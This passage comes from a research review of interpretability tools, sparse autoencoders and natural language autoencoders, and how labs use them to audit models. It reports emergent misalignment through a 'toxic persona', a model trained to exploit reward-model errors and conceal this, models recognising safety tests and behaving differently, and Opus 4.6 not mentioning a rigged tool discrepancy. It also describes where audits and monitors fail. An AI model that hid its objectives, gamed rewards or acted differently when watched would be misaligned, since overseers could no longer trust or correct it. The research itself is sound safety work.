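| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 1 in 400 of the country latents had one consistent effect, but the latents can still matter. In a task where the model learns labels for groups of words from its prompt, removing nine latents from the TopK autoencoder reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine others that were similarly active left it at 93.6 percent on average. The first nine help the model find the right word in the prompt. That word is different each time, so no fixed set of output words could describe their effect.

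The result is weaker evidence against the country latents than it first appears. The mask for the ReLU autoencoder had selected 12,900 latents, nearly a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them may have little to do with countries. A latent for France could also reliably make a model write about France and still fail this test, because the words it promotes depend on the sentence. After "She lives in" it might promote "France" and "Paris", and after "He speaks" it might promote "French". A test that compared the meaning of the resulting text would treat those effects as similar. Clamping a latent to a high value might also have a more uniform effect than removing it. Hoang and colleagues have shown that a latent's effect on individual words varies a lot, which makes exact control difficult, but steering towards a broad topic may require less consistency.

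### Selecting latents for steering

If the main problem is that researchers steer with input latents, they can get better results by testing each latent's effect before using it. Arad and colleagues filtered out latents with low output scores, which improved steering by a factor of two to three and made latents competitive with supervised methods. A gain of that size would raise the AxBench average from 0.165 to about 0.33 to 0.50. The upper end is close to ReFT-r1's 0.543 but far below prompting's 0.894.

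Other studies found smaller gains from the same filter. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), latents selected by output score reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on three models. Selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token gave better results on all three.

*From Input to Output*, whose agent describes what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output, tested selection on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A judge used the two descriptions and their scores to estimate whether each latent would be good for steering. Averaged over cutoffs that rejected different numbers of latents, this selection raised the steering score from 0.140 to only about 0.17. That was 23.2 percent higher than with no selection and 30.5 percent higher than with selection by output score, so filtering by output score did about 6 percent worse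 than not filtering. However, the average includes lenient cutoffs, and Arad and colleagues' gains may depend on a strict one.

A filter can also reject the only latent for a concept. The researcher can then no longer steer towards that concept, and the average score leaves out this failure because it covers only the remaining, easier set of concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning do not have this limitation, because they can start from any concept someone can describe.

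The most favourable result since AxBench comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who questioned the labels as well as the choice of latents. They worked with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and two Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. For labels they used the tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They treated each latent as a classifier for each tag and calculated a version of the F1 score that does not depend on how common the tag is:

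F = 2s / (2s + 999f + 1 − s)

Here s is the share of posts with the tag on which the latent fires, and f is the share of other posts on which it fires. The team chose the factor of 999, which penalizes false alarms heavily and so favors specificity far more than sensitivity. A latent that fires on 60 percent of the tagged posts and 0.1 percent of the others scores 0.46, while one that fires on 90 percent and 1 percent scores 0.15. The team also removed rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs in each forum.

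On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Leaving out the output score lowered the results only modestly. Latents chosen this way also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels. This is surprising because choosing latents by how well they detect a concept had not helped in AxBench, and it counts against the view that detection and control are largely unrelated.

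AxBench started with a fixed concept and looked for a latent, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen considered all pairings of a forum's tags with latents and kept the ones that fitted best. Their 50 pairs therefore probably represent common subjects that the dictionary captures unusually well. For each pair, they also tested every clamping value on 20 instructions and chose the best one.

The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with AxBench's concepts, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than a machine-written description. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags for the same reason. The judge also sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that was clearly about the concept.

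Steering with latents still scored below prompting overall, although it came close on the concept score alone. The remaining difference must therefore come mainly from fluency and instruction following, both of which an edit that damages the model would be expected to harm. A good latent can apparently make a 9-billion-parameter model write about a well-represented subject almost as reliably as a prompt can, but the answer is worse in other respects. The result is much weaker evidence about a concept such as deception, because there are no tags to test a latent against and a developer cannot swap deception for a concept that the dictionary represents better.

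## Do latents reveal things researchers were not looking for?

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe can usually detect it better than a latent can, and a prompt can usually steer towards it better. Probes and prompts are less useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. An autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone choosing them in advance. Researchers have used such lists to learn why training on bad advice made GPT-4o malicious, and to notice that a Claude model had come to represent safety tests as fake. In both cases they used the latents as leads, then tested them in other ways. Since May 2026 there has also been a strong alternative to latents, a method that describes activations in whole sentences.

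### Concepts as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who developed the theory of atomic features, are three of the five authors.) An unknown concept, in their sense, is one the researcher could not have named in advance, even if it turns out to be a familiar one, such as surprise. In a probing or steering test, the researcher names a concept and then tries to detect it or add it to the output, whereas in discovery the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is.

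The distinction is consistent with the negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks, from AxBench, and from an attempt to remove biosecurity-related knowledge from a model. Such results had contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize autoencoders. Peng and colleagues offer ordinary reasons for the negative results. A reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation does, so a probe on latents starts at a disadvantage. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat as a way to steer them.

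In one of their two main examples of success, Movva and co-workers looked for what makes people engage with news headlines. They turned each headline into a vector, trained an autoencoder on the vectors, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

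In the other example, Lindsey and co-workers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 writes a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme before writing the line, and interventions confirmed this. A latent that fired on every animal would have been much less informative about which word the model was planning.

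The distinction fits these results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and one of the group, Movva, worked on one of the two main examples. They also acknowledge that it will not persuade anyone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts. In addition, a list of candidate concepts helps only if it includes the right one, so gaps in coverage, such as the missing London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, matter at least as much for discovery as for probing.

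### Why an imprecise latent can still help

Missed cases do less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Suppose a concept occurs in a share p₁ of one set of documents and p₂ of another. If a latent fires on a share s of the documents with the concept and a share f of those without it, its firing rates in the two sets differ by

(s − f)(p₁ − p₂)

For example, suppose 30 percent of one chatbot's answers contain an apology and 10 percent of another's do. A latent that fires on half of the apologetic answers and 1 percent of the rest would fire on 15.7 percent of the first chatbot's answers and 5.9 percent of the second's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 9.8 but is still easy to see. The researcher can then have people or a language model look for apologies directly. As Peng and colleagues point out, this check doesn't need the latent, and it would reveal a wrong label.

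The formula assumes that the latent is equally reliable in both sets, but absorption can break this assumption. If the latent never fires on one style of apology, and one chatbot prefers that style, the gap may disappear or even reverse. About 65 of 65,000 unrelated latents would also pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance. Fresh data can expose these false leads, but no later check can recover a concept that was left off the list.

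### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and co-workers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Describing the training data as "insecure code" or "wrong car advice" does not explain why the model should also recommend robbing a bank. The team, at OpenAI, used an autoencoder to look for a better description of what the model had learned:

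1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text.
2. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000.
4. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour, limiting each edit so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

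The strongest of the ten fires mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. It also fires on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satire. The team proposes that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with those characters' other habits.

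Some of the supporting evidence does not depend on the autoencoder. The team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, for insecure code, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single latent turned up to 62 percent of its answers malicious, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour. They searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test that extracts the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning and compares it with random subspaces of the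 same size. This is a stronger way to show that the persona was already there than examining a model after it has become misaligned.

The label "toxic persona" still describes only part of the effect. Steering GPT-4o with this latent made it recommend more illegal actions but did not reduce its accuracy, while steering with a latent for satire did. No single latent reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

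The latent was also useful as an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared in those tests at 25 percent bad data for health advice and at 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

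However, the team had chosen this latent using models they knew to be misaligned. To see what they could have found without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. But to learn which of these latents mattered, the team had to steer with them and measure a behaviour they already knew about. They also considered this an easy case, because a grader could easily detect the behaviour and a short fine-tuning run on narrow data had caused it. Extensive training on varied data would change many more latents, making the important ones harder to pick out.

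### Signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests

Anthropic made a similar comparison before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was not trying to explain a particular known failure. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a frontier language model, to the company's knowledge. The team trained an autoencoder on the model's middle layer during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared average latent activations in an early snapshot and the final model.

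One set of prompts were invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. On these prompts, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" showed the largest increase in activation. The team measured it only on the prompts, so the increase could not come from the model saying in its answer that the scenario looked like a test. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also became more active on tests of this kind.

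Someone still had to recognise which latents were important. The top ten for the invented scenarios also included latents for fragments of words, colons in a data format and JavaScript code. People had rewritten the automatic labels of the four latents that the team singled out.

The team then steered away from these latents' directions to test whether the latents affect behaviour. They also tried six other latents related to fiction, dreams or tests, and four directions made by subtracting the activations for contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The last column of the table gives the highest rate that steering away from any one direction produced.

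| Test | Normal answers that mention a test | Normal misaligned actions | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, steering away from ten random latents with edits of the same size reduced mentions of a test less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model. The contrasting prompts provide further evidence that does not depend on the autoencoder. Even after the most effective edits, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of the invented scenarios. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the newer model's better behaviour.

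In an earlier snapshot, the natural activations of the four latents predicted only slightly better than chance whether the model would misbehave when it did not mention a test. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the directions mix awareness of a test with ethical behaviour.

None of the four labels refers to the model being tested. The "fake or suspicious content" latent also fires on false statements and made-up terms, so it would produce many false positives as a detector of tests. But it gave the team a good reason to ask whether the model was treating the scenarios as real, which they investigated directly with steering experiments.

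### Comparing what models write

Latents can also help researchers study text from any source, including other models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and use an autoencoder from Goodfire with 65,536 latents. They record each latent's highest value in the document. To compare two datasets, they calculate the difference in the share of documents on which each latent fires. A language model turns the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge reads the documents to check how often each hypothesized property occurs.

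They first tested the method on known differences between film genres and between tones of voice. They scored how closely the labels of the top five latents matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. On new data, the method produced the hypothesis that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other frontier models, and the judge confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points.

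The team compared its method's total token use with that of two methods that use only language models. In these, a model reads pairs of answers and lists their differences, then summarises or clusters the lists. The table gives the total for each method.

| Comparison | Latents | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three recent models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
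| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Prompts that mention testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The method based on latents required roughly an eighth to a half as many tokens as the other methods. The reduction was largest when the team compared many models, because it could reuse each document's latent values, while the other methods required processing the answers again for each comparison. On average, the hypotheses from latents also described larger differences.

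Jiang and colleagues also used latents to find properties that unexpectedly occur together. For two latents i and j, they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / p(i)p(j)] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of documents on which latent i fires and p(i, j) is the share on which both fire. The result is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. The team kept pairs with high values and dissimilar labels, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

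To test reliability, the researchers added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. In one case, these were in Croatian and full of emojis. If a Croatian latent fires on exactly those ten texts, and an emoji latent fires on them and ten others, the two latents have a normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of 0.85. The method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same 1,000 texts and could name up to ten correlations found the planted combinations inconsistently when the researchers shuffled the texts.

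This comparison somewhat favours the latents, because a dictionary of this size has about 2 billion possible pairs, and a person has to look through those that pass the filters, while the language model had to choose ten. However, the latents produce the same list each time.

Peng and colleagues mention similar findings by other teams. One team learned from latents that a larger OLMo 2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Another found that in the human preference data developers use to train chatbots, people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses emphasising environmental sustainability.

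These uses assume less about latents than most others do. The latents do not have to be units that any model uses, and they do not have to recur in another training run. A second dictionary might suggest different hypotheses, but researchers can check each one against the text.

### The auditing game

The searches of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed because the dictionaries contained relevant latents. In 2025, Marks and co-workers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective, and teams then tried to work out what it was. The game led to a clear example of what can happen when a dictionary lacks relevant latents.

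The objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The model's training text included invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To find the root cause, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models, and not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in recipes.

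*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier success at this task relied heavily on access to the training data. When Bricken and co-workers gave the task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training text did not include the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for incriminating text. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because the concept that matters may be rare in the available text or never stated there explicitly.

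### Turning activations into sentences

Like a sparse autoencoder, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, compresses an activation and rebuilds it. Its compressed form is a passage of English, so it does not need a latent for every concept. Researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's latents after training, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as having an English description that "takes the place of the code".

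An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and z is the text, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Untrained copies write nonsense, because they have never met an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, with attention to what a language model would need for predicting the next word. They train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage the reconstructions typically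 explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance.

They then train the two models together. The verbaliser writes several explanations of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that give the smallest reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns to turn the explanations back into activations. In the finished NLAs, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

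This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, so the team added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. They also checked for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

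### What the explanations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model was too quick to treat users as foreign speakers. The team suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.

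In another case, the team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The team checked this by tracing the influence of sparse autoencoder latents on the answer. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The latents therefore helped to confirm something the team had first seen in the NLA's explanations.

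The team also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They took explanations of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. The measure fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. However, it can miss obvious cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model stated its awareness more often than the measure detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant part of a long response.

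### NLAs and latents in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared the two methods on the model with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer, on general text that excluded the invented documents. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations that linked this to known reward-model biases. Latents did not reliably help in any setting. They revealed individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

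The NLA had an important advantage because its two models started as copies of the model under investigation, so they had already learned about the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder could only learn directions from activations on general text, where the concept rarely or never appeared. The comparison is realistic for a developer, who would have the model's weights, but it doesn't show that an NLA is better at interpreting activations when both methods have the same information.

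The result also depended on the NLA's layer and on what text the agents could search. An NLA trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. The team had extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but makes comparison with earlier results harder.

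### How the explanations go wrong

NLA explanations often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for their themes.

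Researchers can check a claim about the text, but they have no direct way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something that is not in the activation. A latent can have the wrong label, but it fires when the activation lies far enough in a certain direction, which takes much less computation and leaves little room to add information. An NLA might also miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

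*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations for Qwen3-8B contain knowledge that the model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, with little loss of explained variance, so an auditor may not need to train a new one for each version.

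### Use in laboratories and companies in late 2026

Anthropic continues to use sparse autoencoders alongside newer methods. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists latents among the practical tools of the alignment assessment, together with attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence an output, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic also used latents for the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, along with emotion vectors and activation verbalisers. In May, the company introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where it wrote that it had learned a great deal from tools such as sparse autoencoders, but that they "don't speak for themselves", since researchers still have to interpret the output. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on autoencoders that average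 over a whole turn of a conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes white-box analyses of the models' internals. That term covers probes and NLAs as well as latents, so we can't tell from the term alone whether Anthropic still used latents in that audit.

In OpenAI's persona study, Wang and colleagues wrote that latents had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods of studying activations, and they proposed using latents in a system that warns of unexpected misalignment. This is evidence of interest in 2025, but it does not establish that OpenAI now uses such a system.

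Goodfire has withdrawn its public tools. In September 2024 it released an interface that let people find and change latents in Llama 3 8B, and it later offered latents for Llama 3.3 70B through an API, which Jiang and colleagues used. According to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, both are deprecated; the notice gives no reason. The company has since published its research on neurons. Neuronpedia, by contrast, has added the new method to its existing service. In a May 2026 post, also called *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced more sparse autoencoders and a collaboration with Anthropic on NLAs.

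One reason to keep both methods is that NLAs need more compute than sparse autoencoders. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain a single activation, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript in full would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and they rule out explaining every token during a large training run. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes use so little compute that they might be able to monitor such a run.
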